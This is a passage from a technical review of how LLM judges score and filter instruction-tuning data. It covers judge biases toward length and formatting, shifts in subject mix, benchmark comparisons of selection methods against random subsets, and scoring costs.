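measured in standard deviations of length. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since length then accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. But it moves the average length by 0.44 standard deviations at AlpaGasus's cutoff and by 0.73 at DEITA's. The average selected response would be longer than 67% of the pool in the first case and 77% in the second. In a random subset, r is zero and the average length moves only by chance.

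The same is true of features that a response either has or lacks. If half the responses in the pool used bullet points and the judge scored those responses half a standard deviation higher, bullet points would appear in about 68% of the pairs selected at AlpaGasus's cutoff and 78% at DEITA's.

These figures assume that there are no ties, that the developer selects on this score alone, and that the correlation is the same at the top of the scale as elsewhere. Real filters break all three to some degree. AlpaGasus's scores have many ties, and DEITA adds a diversity filter. A judge that penalises one-line answers but scores 200-word and 400-word answers the same would have a high r over the whole pool and cause a smaller shift than the formula predicts. Response lengths are also skewed, so their logarithm usually fits a normal curve better.

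The value of r can reflect quality as well as bias. Longer responses may be better on average, in which case an accurate judge would also select more of them.

### How large the biases are

The correlation of 0.3 is only an example. A developer can measure r for a particular judge and pool, and published benchmarks give some idea of which preferences to look for.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues built one of these, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026). For stylistic features, they had a model add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They then measured how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse answer. The table gives this percentage for four of their 18 judges.

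| Feature added to the worse answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Confident tone | 35.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Citations | 28.2% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

The first three judges compared the answers side by side. The Skywork reward model scores each answer separately, so its results are closer to what happens in a filter. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the closest match to the ChatGPT judge in AlpaGasus and DEITA, and it was far more biased than the newer models.

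The percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because judges also change their choices for other reasons. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, the edits turned 384 of Claude's correct choices into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong choices into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by about 2 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

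A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its biases. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that both chose correctly 83% of the time before the edits, but the edits reversed 11.4% of one model's correct choices and 23.3% of the other's. Small models fine-tuned for judging did worse, with reversal rates from 23.9% to 42.4%. This is a concern for trained scorers, which are also small fine-tuned models.

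The best evidence on direct rating comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They had seven judges rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, before and after changes that left the content the same. These are the average shifts for Llama-3.1-8B over 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks:

| Change to the answer | Shift in score |
|---|---|
| A note that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |
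| A few scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few extra phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| A label attributing it to GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| A label attributing it to GPT-2 | −0.38 |

The extra phrases barely changed the score, while length reversed many choices in JudgeBiasBench. The edits differed, and a small bias can reverse a close comparison but may not change a rating, so pairwise results can't be converted directly into an r for a filter. The extra phrases also lengthened each answer only slightly, whereas responses in a real pool can differ in length tenfold or more.

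A judge can be right to prefer the longer answer. In Soumik's tests, some of the five judges preferred padded answers, but all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the alternative was a cut-off version of it.

Of these changes, the note about careful revision is the closest to a confident tone, because it claims quality without adding content. It raised Llama's scores by about half a standard deviation, the same amount as in the bullet-point example. Positive cues raised stronger judges' scores less. The five changes that tended to raise scores raised GPT-4.1's by an average of only 0.02 points, though negative cues still lowered them by 0.36.

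Most of the evidence on formatting comes from side-by-side comparisons, including the strong preferences for markdown that Soumik measured. The Skywork result suggests that the preference persists when a model scores answers separately, but that result comes from a reward model, not a prompted judge.

A judge's bias towards its own model family can matter when several models wrote the pool. Under the cutoff that Chen and colleagues used, ChatGPT passed 17.75% of Alpaca's original responses and about 26% of GPT-4's. If a developer combined the two sets, GPT-4's share would rise from half of the pool to about 60% of the selected set. The increase may be entirely deserved, because GPT-4 was the better model and both writers came from OpenAI, but it shows how easily a filter can change the mix of writers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds that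 a small judge trained on a larger model's output may inherit the larger model's bias towards its own text, which would affect trained scorers too.

### Subjects the judge knows less about

Judges are good at catching some factual errors. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* used GPT-4o to put errors into good answers, which lowered GPT-4o's average rating of them from 9.12 to 4.00 and GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38. But a model can usually recognise an error it can insert on purpose, so the test doesn't show how judges score false claims about things they don't know.

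A judge's ignorance of a subject can also change the selected set without lowering the subject's average score. A judge that is unsure about a subject may give most of its pairs middling scores. Suppose the subject's scores have the same average as the rest of the pool but vary 30% less. A cutoff that passes 17.75% of the familiar pairs would pass only about 9% of the unfamiliar ones. A cutoff that passes 2% of the familiar pairs would pass less than 0.2% of the unfamiliar ones, so the subject would almost disappear from the selected set.

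The biases also vary by subject. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the note about careful revision raised Llama's scores by 0.41 points on school maths problems and by 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. This may be because the judge relies more on such cues when it can't check the answer.

There is less evidence about how well judges work across languages. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to filter web text line by line, but only in English. It cautions that a model may judge less well in languages with little training text. A developer with a multilingual pool should compare the judge with human readers in each language.

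### What happened to AlpaGasus's coding examples

Chen and colleagues give one of the few published breakdowns of what a judge removed. Of the 718 pairs in Alpaca that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, 85 remained after filtering. The filter removed 88.16% of these coding pairs, compared with 82.25% of the whole pool.

If coding pairs had been kept at the average rate, about 127 would have remained. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 20, so ChatGPT almost certainly gave these pairs lower scores. This could be bias, or Alpaca's code could have contained more mistakes than its other responses. Running the rejected programs would help tell the two apart.

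Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller filtered model's weak code generation on the WizardLM test set to the higher removal rate for coding pairs, but ChatGPT's lower scores account for only about 42 of the 633 coding pairs removed. Randomly selecting a subset of the same size would have removed about 591.

On HumanEval, which checks code by running it, the filtered models scored slightly higher than both the full-data models and the random controls, although the random controls should have had about 127 coding pairs each. The filtered model also did not always do worse when GPT-4 compared the answers. In one example that the researchers chose, the larger filtered model wrote correct code, while the full-data model gave only a regular expression.

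The count is rough because it includes any pair that mentions Python and leaves out most pairs about SQL or HTML. It is good evidence that a filter with no category limits can change the mix of subjects, but weak evidence that this change made the model worse at coding.

### From the selected data to the trained model

A full test of inherited bias would measure a judge's preference, filter a pool with that judge, and check whether a model trained on the selected data shows the same preference, compared with a model trained on randomly selected data. Few studies do even part of this. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of selection methods for instruction tuning, found that existing studies didn't evaluate bias or fairness.

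More recent papers do discuss the risk. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) mentions that selection could over-represent the most common kinds of example, or keep harmful and incorrect ones. *Task–Specificity Score* (2026) says that if the scoring model assigned higher probability to some dialects or writing styles than others, the filter would keep too many examples written in them. Both papers describe these harms as possibilities and do not measure them.

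The most detailed evidence on dialect comes from filters for pretraining text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) pointed out that many such filters treat Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing, which is a value judgement about whose language belongs in the data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters, including some that use a language model to rate the text. Thirteen were more likely to remove web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American Language than pages it had labelled as White Mainstream English.

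That result is hard to interpret. The pages labelled African American Language were about a third shorter on average, so a filter that favours long text would remove more of them whatever their dialect. The labels were also unreliable. Native speakers who checked pages from a related collection found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of those the classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should probably remove. Deas and colleagues also didn't train a model on the filtered text, so their experiment can't show whether the filtering affects a model's answers.

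Two other studies tested trained models, though neither isolates a judge's bias. *SCAR* (2024) presents a method that selects pairs for consistent style, and measures how differently the trained models wrote about different social groups, on a scale where lower is fairer. Models trained on subsets of the same human-written data scored from 0.80 to 2.42, depending on the selection method. The model trained on SCAR's own subset scored 2.33 and the one trained on the full dataset scored 1.03, which the paper describes as comparable. The choice of method may affect fairness, but without repeated training runs it's hard to know how much of the variation is noise.

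*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) filtered a well-known dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour to test whether models trained on it learn to associate harm with words for social groups. Two of the three models refused less often after training on the filtered version than on the full one, and the third changed little. Models trained on the filtered version still refused between 17% and 23% of safe requests. These results show that removing examples can change how often a model refuses. A judge that rates helpfulness might have a similar effect by giving low scores to refusals, even correct ones, but this experiment doesn't test that.

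Studies of model-written data address a different question, because the researchers have a model add the feature to the responses. Work on preference leakage belongs to this group, as does an experiment in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 10, 30 or 50 answers, using either clean answers or ones that GPT-4o had rewritten to add features such as padding or an emotional tone while keeping a high score. A GPT-4o evaluator rated the models trained on rewritten answers 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than those trained on clean ones.

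JudgeLM, an evaluator built on a different model, rated the models trained on the rewritten answers above those trained on the clean ones at all three training set sizes, so the apparent harm depended on the evaluator. The harm also disappeared when the researchers mixed 50 answers of either kind with 1,000 Alpaca pairs. The GPT-4o evaluator's score was then 8.79 with the rewritten answers and 8.74 with the clean ones. A few biased examples in a larger training set may do little harm, but a filter can change the whole set.

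### Checks before training

The cheapest check is to compare the selected pairs with the pool. For each feature, the developer computes

shift = (average in the selected set − average in the pool) / standard deviation in the pool

A short program can do this for response length, number of list items, share of code, language and source dataset. If the developer selected on the score alone, dividing the shift by the selection intensity gives a rough estimate of r. A length shift of 0.44 at AlpaGasus's cutoff would give an r of about 0.3.

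With several thousand selected pairs, even small shifts are easy to see. In a random subset of 9,229 pairs, chance would usually move an average by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Shifts in rare features are harder to measure. For example, a dialect that appears in one pair out of 10,000 would have only about five examples in a pool the size of Alpaca's, too few to measure a shift.

This comparison shows that the set changed, but not whether the change was justified. The developer can test this as the bias benchmarks do, by changing one feature in each of a few hundred pairs and having the judge score both versions. Xu and colleagues used 500 questions from each benchmark, which gave a standard error of about 0.07 points on their 10-point scale. A test of the same size would need 500 edits and 1,000 ratings per feature, about 2% as many ratings as AlpaGasus needed for its pool. Someone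 should read a sample of the edits, because a careless rewrite can change the quality as well as the style.

Developers who run an open-weight judge can also check its internal activations for signs of bias. Xu and colleagues trained a simple detector on these activations to predict when a misleading cue would lower the judge's score for an answer by at least a point. On three benchmarks not used to train it, the detector ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. Nobody seems to have used such a detector in a filter yet.

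### Selecting within categories and matching on length

Stratified selection preserves the mix of subjects by ranking the pairs within each category and keeping the same share of each. It would keep about 127 of AlpaGasus's coding pairs instead of 85. It needs category labels, which can come from keywords, the source dataset or a small tagging model.

Selecting within categories preserves the pool's mix of subjects but doesn't guarantee a better model. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the categories balanced but never trained a model on a balanced set. The 42 extra coding pairs would all have scores below 4.5, so if ChatGPT was right about them, the developer would be adding worse code. Selecting within categories also doesn't remove other biases, since the judge can still give the longest answers in every category the highest scores. A minimum number of pairs for each important subject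 is a reasonable compromise because it protects small subjects without forcing the whole set to match the pool.

Matching on length works in much the same way. The developer sorts the pool into, say, ten length bands and keeps the same share of top-scoring pairs from each. The selected set then has about the same distribution of lengths as the pool, and no pair has to be scored again.

Whether this helps depends on whether length has training value of its own. Let a be the correlation between a pair's score and its training value, and b the correlation between its length and its training value. After removing the part of the score that length predicts, the correlation between score and training value becomes

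(a − r·b) / √(1 − r²)

Suppose a is 0.4 and r is 0.3. If length has no training value, b is 0 and matching on length raises the correlation slightly, to 0.42. If b is also 0.3, matching lowers the correlation to about 0.32, making the filter worse. The second case is quite possible for Alpaca, where Zhao and colleagues found that the longest responses made good training data.

A length-matched set is therefore more useful as a test of whether the scores reflect anything besides length than as a default. This test takes one more training run, which is 14 minutes at AlpaGasus's scale. Neither AlpaGasus nor DEITA includes this comparison.

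### Changing the prompt or adding judges

Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict reduces its preference for formatting but doesn't remove it. In Soumik's side-by-side comparisons, this lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. It takes one call per comparison, but the longer output costs more. Adding a scoring rubric and running each comparison in both orders doubled the number of calls and left Claude's preference at 0.73, above the original 0.68. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every model.

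As with an evaluator, the developer can show the judge a plain-text copy and keep the formatted original for training. This takes almost no extra work, but it isn't suitable for code or tables, where the layout is part of the answer.

Using judges from several developers reduces bias only when the judges' biases differ. Averaging Soumik's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gives a preference for length of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for Gemini alone. For markdown the average is still 0.51, because two of the three share the preference. These figures come from pairwise comparisons, so averaging them only approximates what a panel would do when rating one instruction-response pair at a time. Anyone combining such ratings should first put them on a common scale, because otherwise the judge whose scores vary most will have the most influence on the result.

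There is little evidence that a panel selects better training data. The set Pang and colleagues selected with three judges did little better than a random one, and they didn't test it for bias. A panel also multiplies the cost of scoring. Soumik estimates about $0.001 per evaluation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4, with two calls per evaluation. At those rates, scoring Alpaca's 52,002 pairs would cost about $52 with Gemini and $780 with Claude, though rating one response at a time should cost less. A developer can first test the panel on 2,000 random pairs and compare each judge's r for the features that matter. If all the judges have the same preference, paying for the full panel won't remove it.

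## Whether the scores still help with larger pools and other datasets

Most of the pools in the comparisons with random selection held fewer than 400,000 pairs, but developers of open models now often work with millions. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on pools closer to that size and found that many methods did no better than random selection. Neither study tested an outside judge, meaning one separate from the model being trained, so their results don't show whether scores from such a judge would help.

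### Ten thousand pairs from a million

Xia and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of two pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has just over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them machine-written. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and its English part has about 440,000. The researchers left out AlpaGasus and DEITA because they thought it would cost too much to have an outside model score so much data. They tested six methods that don't need one:

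- **SelectIT** has a model rate each pair and adjusts the rating for the model's confidence.
- **Cherry** picks pairs whose responses remain hard to predict even with the instruction.
- **Cross-entropy** picks the pairs that the base model predicts worst.
- **LESS** picks pairs that would change the model in the same direction as a set of target examples.
- **DiverseEvol** repeatedly adds the examples least like those it already has.
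- **ZIP** picks text that compresses poorly, because such text repeats itself less.

The table gives average scores on BBH, GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. IFEval counts twice, once with strict and once with lenient marking. I worked out the random averages from the five draws.

| Training set | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
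|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five draws | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Random, worst to best draw | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cherry | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
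| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Longest examples | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

Xia and colleagues report that none of the six methods was significantly better than random selection, but their significance test was weak. It seems to have compared each method's scores with random selection's scores without pairing them by benchmark. MMLU scores are near 68% and IFEval scores near 40%, so a difference of one or two points between methods is hidden by the much larger differences between benchmarks. On WildChat with Qwen, ZIP had a higher average than every random draw, yet its p-value was 0.31.

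A simple count supports their conclusion better. A method that is no different from random selection has a one-in-six chance of beating all five random draws and the same chance of losing to all five. Across the 24 comparisons in the table, we would expect about four of each. The six methods beat all five draws five times and lost to all five ten times. This count is rough because the comparisons share their random draws, but it gives no sign that the methods helped overall.

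The draws themselves differed by up to 2.4 points, which is a warning about any study that trains only one random control.

### A model rating its own training data

SelectIT comes closest to judge scoring. It asks a model to rate a pair from 1 to 5 and reads the probability of each score. Let k be the most likely score and p its probability. SelectIT multiplies k by the average gap between p and the other four probabilities. Because the five probabilities add up to 1, the result is

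s = k · (5p − 1) / 4

SelectIT gives a pair 3.0 if the model puts all its probability on a score of 3, but only 2.5 if the model puts 60% on a 5. The probability-weighted average that Wang and colleagues used would reverse this ranking, since the second pair would average at least 3.4. SelectIT therefore favours pairs that are easy to rate, which may not be the most useful for training.

SelectIT then repeats the rating with several differently worded prompts and lowers the score when the results disagree:

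score = mean(s) / (1 + α · standard deviation(s))

The full version averages the scores from several models and gives larger models more weight. For Qwen, Xia and colleagues used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 models. For Llama, they used only the 8-billion-parameter model they were about to train.

SelectIT trailed the random average in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues also found that it did worse than random selection in all six settings they tested. This is fairly strong evidence against SelectIT but much weaker evidence against judges in general, because SelectIT has a model rate its own training data, while an outside judge can be a much stronger model. A model that doesn't know when the bullet hit Trump's ear, or how to solve a hard equation, can't use that knowledge to rate examples.

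### Clusters, length and the full pool

Xia and colleagues also argue that diversity matters more than quality in a large pool. They divided OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring examples from each one. This raised the cross-entropy result by 3.2 points on Qwen and 4.9 on Llama but barely changed SelectIT's results. Even with clustering, none of the four scores they tested reached the average for random selection on either model.

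Taking examples from every cluster makes the selected set more diverse but also more like a random one, so the improvement may have come from limiting the damage done by a bad score. It therefore doesn't show that diversity is more important than quality. Clustering might have quite a different effect with a good quality score.

Choosing the longest examples within each cluster beat all five random draws from both pools on Llama, but was about level with random selection on Qwen. The researchers suggest that weaker base models gain more from long texts. When they selected 50,000 examples from OpenHermes instead of 10,000, the best random draw for Llama scored slightly higher than length-based selection, 55.62 to 55.35. The larger experiment is less dependable because three of its results for Llama on WildChat, including SelectIT's, exactly match the 10,000-example figures on every benchmark.

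The full pool beat the random average in all four settings. The lead was largest for Llama on OpenHermes, at 4.2 points, and most of it came from GSM8K, where the full pool scored 73.2% and the random sets averaged 57.2%. In that setting, a developer who wanted better maths would probably have gained more from keeping more data than from choosing 10,000 examples more carefully. Using the full pool also required far more training, which the next section compares with the cost of scoring.

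### Selecting from 5.8 million pairs

Ivison and colleagues built a pool of 5.8 million examples by taking everything in the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open model with a hand-assembled training set. About 94% of the pool came from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca, which has GPT models answer FLAN-style questions.

The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B for each test. They did this once with a random pool of 200,000 examples and once with all 5.8 million. "Balanced" random selection takes the same number from each source where possible. The similarity methods, including RDS+, choose pairs that resemble examples of the target task. Perplexity measures how poorly the base model predicts a text.

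| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Cherry | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A method can do worse when it has more examples to choose from because the selection intensity is higher. Taking 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps 5% of the pool, an intensity of about 2.1. Taking them from 5.8 million keeps 0.17%, an intensity of about 3.2, so the selected examples are more extreme on whatever the score measures. This improves the training set if high scores go with high training value, but makes it worse if they go with low training value or an unhelpful preference.

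Cherry, for example, selected a large share of its data from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model trained on its selection from the full pool scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval, far above random selection, but 46.6 on SQuAD, a reading test where random selection scored 83.6.

A judge's scores could help more or less as the pool grows. DEITA's trained scorers did better in all four comparisons when they chose from a full pool instead of 50,000 examples, which suggests that their scores were related to training value. But those pools had at most 300,000 examples.

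Coarse scores also leave too many candidates in a pool this large. If AlpaGasus's cutoff passed the same share of this pool as it did of Alpaca, about a million pairs would qualify. A developer who wanted only 10,000 would have to choose among them by some other rule, and would gain almost nothing from starting with 5.8 million pairs instead of 200,000.

### How RDS+ uses the target task

RDS+ needs some examples of the task that the developer wants the model to do. It then works in four steps:

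1. Run every pair in the pool, and every target example, through a language model.
2. Turn each one into an embedding by averaging the model's internal states.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each target example and each pair in the pool.
4. Let each target example take its most similar remaining pair in turn until the training set is full.

The average in the second step gives later tokens more weight:

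e(x) = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Here, hᵢ is the model's final-layer state at token i and L is the number of tokens. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later states get more weight because each state reflects only the text up to that point. The weighting helped a little, as using equal weights lowered the average result on the smaller pool from 46.4 to 45.8. Comparing only the prompts, without the responses, lowered it to 43.2.

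RDS+ can work from very few examples. For GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues used eight sample problems to select training pairs, about 1,250 for each problem. The trained model answered 33.9% of the test correctly, compared with 17.4% after random selection. Gains on the broad tests were small, only 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.8 on BBH.

RDS+'s overall lead of nearly ten points over random selection depends heavily on AlpacaEval, where RDS+ scored 53.5% and plain random selection scored 15.1%. This version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gap. Without AlpacaEval, the lead over plain random selection is about five points. Each RDS+ result also comes from a single training run, while the random selection figures are averages of three runs.

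Selecting one training set for all seven tests is a more realistic job. RDS+ does this by going through the tests in turn, each time adding the unselected pair with the greatest similarity to any of that test's examples. Averaging the similarities across tests instead scored three points lower, because GSM8K's similarities were higher than AlpacaEval's and would dominate the selection. With 326,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for Tülu 2's original mixture. In a second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 examples from the sources of the newer Tülu 3, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 1.4 points.

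### What a general quality score can't know

A judge that rates general quality gives a pair the same score whatever the developer wants to build. A perfect translation will outrank a clumsy but correct maths solution, even if the model is meant for maths. RDS+ can't check answers, so a wrong solution that resembles a GSM8K problem may rank as highly as a right one. A developer with a known target could have a judge remove the worst pairs and then use RDS+ on the rest, though Ivison and colleagues don't test this combination.

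The results for LESS also suggest that its performance depends on the target examples it is given. Ivison and colleagues gave it examples of each test, and LESS beat balanced random selection by two points on the smaller pool. Xia and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. LESS fell behind the random average in three of four settings. The two studies used different models and pools, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

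When a developer doesn't know the target tasks, selecting data for a guessed target can work worse than selecting at random. Ivison and colleagues tried RDS+ with difficult user questions from Arena-Hard instead of examples from their seven tests. On the Tülu 2 pool, this averaged 50.4, almost as good as using the real targets. On the Tülu 3 pool, it averaged 67.3, more than seven points below random selection. The resulting Tülu 3 model had the highest AlpacaEval score in that comparison, but it did much worse on SQuAD and on TydiQA's multilingual questions.

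A judge's prompt can involve a similar guess. A prompt that asks for "helpfulness" is less specific than a set of target questions, but it probably still favours full, conversational answers over the short ones that a reading test needs.

### DEITA's scorers on whole datasets

*DataPrep-Bench* tests DEITA's two trained scorers on data outside the pools DEITA's developers used. For each of six subject areas, the researchers collected 8 to 14 public training sets and averaged each scorer's scores over each set. They then fine-tuned three base models on each set, tested them on the subject, and calculated the correlation between the average scores and the test results.

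The table shows the strength of each correlation, from 0 to 1, but not its direction. An asterisk marks a model whose correlation, judging by the published three-model averages, ran in the opposite direction from the other two.

| Subject | Datasets | Quality, Qwen2.5-7B | Quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Quality, Mistral-7B | Complexity, Qwen2.5-7B | Complexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Complexity, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
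| General | 14 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Maths | 10 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Science | 9 | 0.08* | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Medicine | 8 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Finance | 8 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.15* | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Law | 8 | 0.46 | 0.59* | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

None of the 36 correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.71 with only eight datasets. The quality score's correlation also changed sign between models in science, finance and law, so in each of these subjects a developer relying on the score would have chosen worse datasets for at least one model.

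Chance could produce most of these reversals. Even if a score had no relation to the results, its correlation over eight datasets would often reach 0.4 or -0.4. For each of medicine, finance and law, only one of the eight datasets is about the subject, so that dataset can strongly affect the correlation.

Another reason is that the same data can help one model and hurt another. In a separate part of the benchmark, an agent running on Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote training data from law textbooks. Adding its data to Dolly lowered Qwen's average on legal tests from 74.5 to 56.5 but raised Llama's from 69.5 to 73.5. DEITA's scores depend only on the training data, so they stay the same whichever model is trained on it.

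*DataPrep-Bench* compares whole datasets, whereas a filter selects pairs within a pool, so the scores may still be useful for filtering despite weak correlations between datasets. Suppose a scorer always rates correct maths solutions above wrong ones and good conversations above bad ones, but gives conversations higher scores overall. It would filter either kind of data well. On a maths test, though, the conversation datasets would have high scores and poor results, so the correlation would be negative.

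The Distributional Alignment Score, created by the benchmark's own developers, is its best metric overall. It compares the embeddings of 5,000 examples from a candidate dataset with those of a reference dataset on the subject, and gives a higher score when the two sets are closer. Its average correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86 in general text, maths, science and medicine, but only 0.36 in law and 0.18 in finance. Like RDS+, it uses information about the test's subject, which DEITA's scorers don't. Independent researchers would need to test it on other datasets before a developer could rely on the size of its lead.

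QuRating learns its scores from a strong model's comparisons between texts, yet how well they work still depends on the subject. Its rating for required expertise did well in maths and science, with average correlations of 0.69 and 0.72, but the researchers report that it failed on general text and medicine.

### How much of the text is answer

Necula and colleagues tested pairs within a dataset, which is closer to what a filter does. They used four measures to divide the data into thirds, and the ratio of response length to prompt length was the best. The others were total length, the similarity between prompt and response embeddings, and the rarity of the words in the response.

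They also checked whether the results for one measure were due to the other. In Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, 48.7% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the top third for similarity, and training on that third produced the best model of the three. In FLAN, 49.2% of them were in the middle third, which produced the best model there. When the researchers removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and divided the rest by similarity again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the high-similarity examples barely changed the results for the ratio.

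The ratio partly separates writing tasks from labelling tasks. One high-ratio FLAN example asks for a positive restaurant-style review, and its answer is a full review. A low-ratio example supplies a long review, and its answer is the single word "positive". The median prompt has 44 tokens in FLAN's top third and 113.5 in the rest, while the median answer has 24.5 tokens in the top third and 3 in the rest. So for the same total number of tokens, the top third gives the model many more answer tokens to learn from.

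The ratio is therefore useful for pools like FLAN, and so for the pool drawn mostly from FLAN and Open Orca. It would probably help less in a pool of conversations where nearly every answer is long. The experiment used only a tenth of each training set, and none of the four measures was a judge's score for the training pairs.

A developer could check a judge the same way, by removing the pairs with the highest ratios, dividing the rest into thirds by the judge's score, and training a separate model on each third. If the top third still produced the best model, the score would contain information that the ratio doesn't.

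### Noisy pools, small budgets and no known target

The formula that predicts how far selection shifts response length can also be applied to training value. If ρ is the correlation between a pair's score and its training value, and σ is the spread of training value in the pool, then

gain over random ≈ ρ · i(p) · σ

where the gain is in average training value per pair. The formula treats each pair's value as fixed, which is only roughly true because the value depends on the rest of the set. But it helps explain where a judge should be worth using.

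A noisy pool has a larger σ, so avoiding its worst pairs helps more. DEITA's results fit this. Its scorers beat random selection by 0.64 and 0.74 points on the poorer of its two full pools, and by 0.43 and 0.35 points on the richer one. If a developer has already removed broken answers and duplicates, filtering with a judge has less left to improve.

Selection intensity rises as the budget shrinks relative to the pool. With a pool of 5.8 million pairs, it is about 3.2 for a budget of 10,000, 2.0 for 326,000 and 0.9 for 2.5 million, so even a good score can do much less for a developer who plans to keep nearly half the pool. But a small budget doesn't help if ρ is close to zero. Xia and colleagues kept only about 1% of OpenHermes, and SelectIT still didn't beat random selection.

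ρ depends on what the model is being trained to do. When the developer has even a few examples of the target task, similarity to those examples probably predicts training value better than general quality does. A judge makes more sense when the model has to handle requests that nobody can list in advance. Even then, the filter is worth using only if it beats balanced random selection, which takes no extra computation. On the Tülu 2 pool of 326,000 examples, balancing the sources alone raised the average from 44.5 to 47.5.

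Testing an outside judge at this scale would require scoring a million pairs once. The developer could then select 10,000 pairs from a random 50,000 of them, from a random 200,000 and from the full million, and compare each selection with five random draws. If the score tracks training value, its lead over random selection should grow as the pool does. If the lead shrinks, the stricter selection is probably magnifying one of the judge's biases.

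## Deciding whether the scoring is worth its cost

Filtering saves money on training, but the developer first has to pay to score the whole pool. Diddee and Ippolito priced both when they tested AlpaGasus, DEITA and Cherry. They counted OpenAI's API charges for AlpaGasus and, for everything else, the rent of a machine with eight A6000 GPUs, about $8 an hour.

### Scoring and training on four pools

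| Pool | Pairs | AlpaGasus scoring | DEITA scoring | Cherry scoring | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| Dolly | 15,000 | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct | 200,000 | $50.00 | $130.00 | $427.00 | $216.00 |

For each of the four pools, AlpaGasus scoring costs less than one training run on the full pool. DEITA scoring costs more than that run on three of the pools, and Cherry scoring costs more on all four. These costs are nearly the same whether the developer keeps 1,000 pairs or 10,000, because every pair in the pool needs a score. Scoring Alpaca with all three methods to see which works best would cost $157.61, about ten times the price of training on the full pool.

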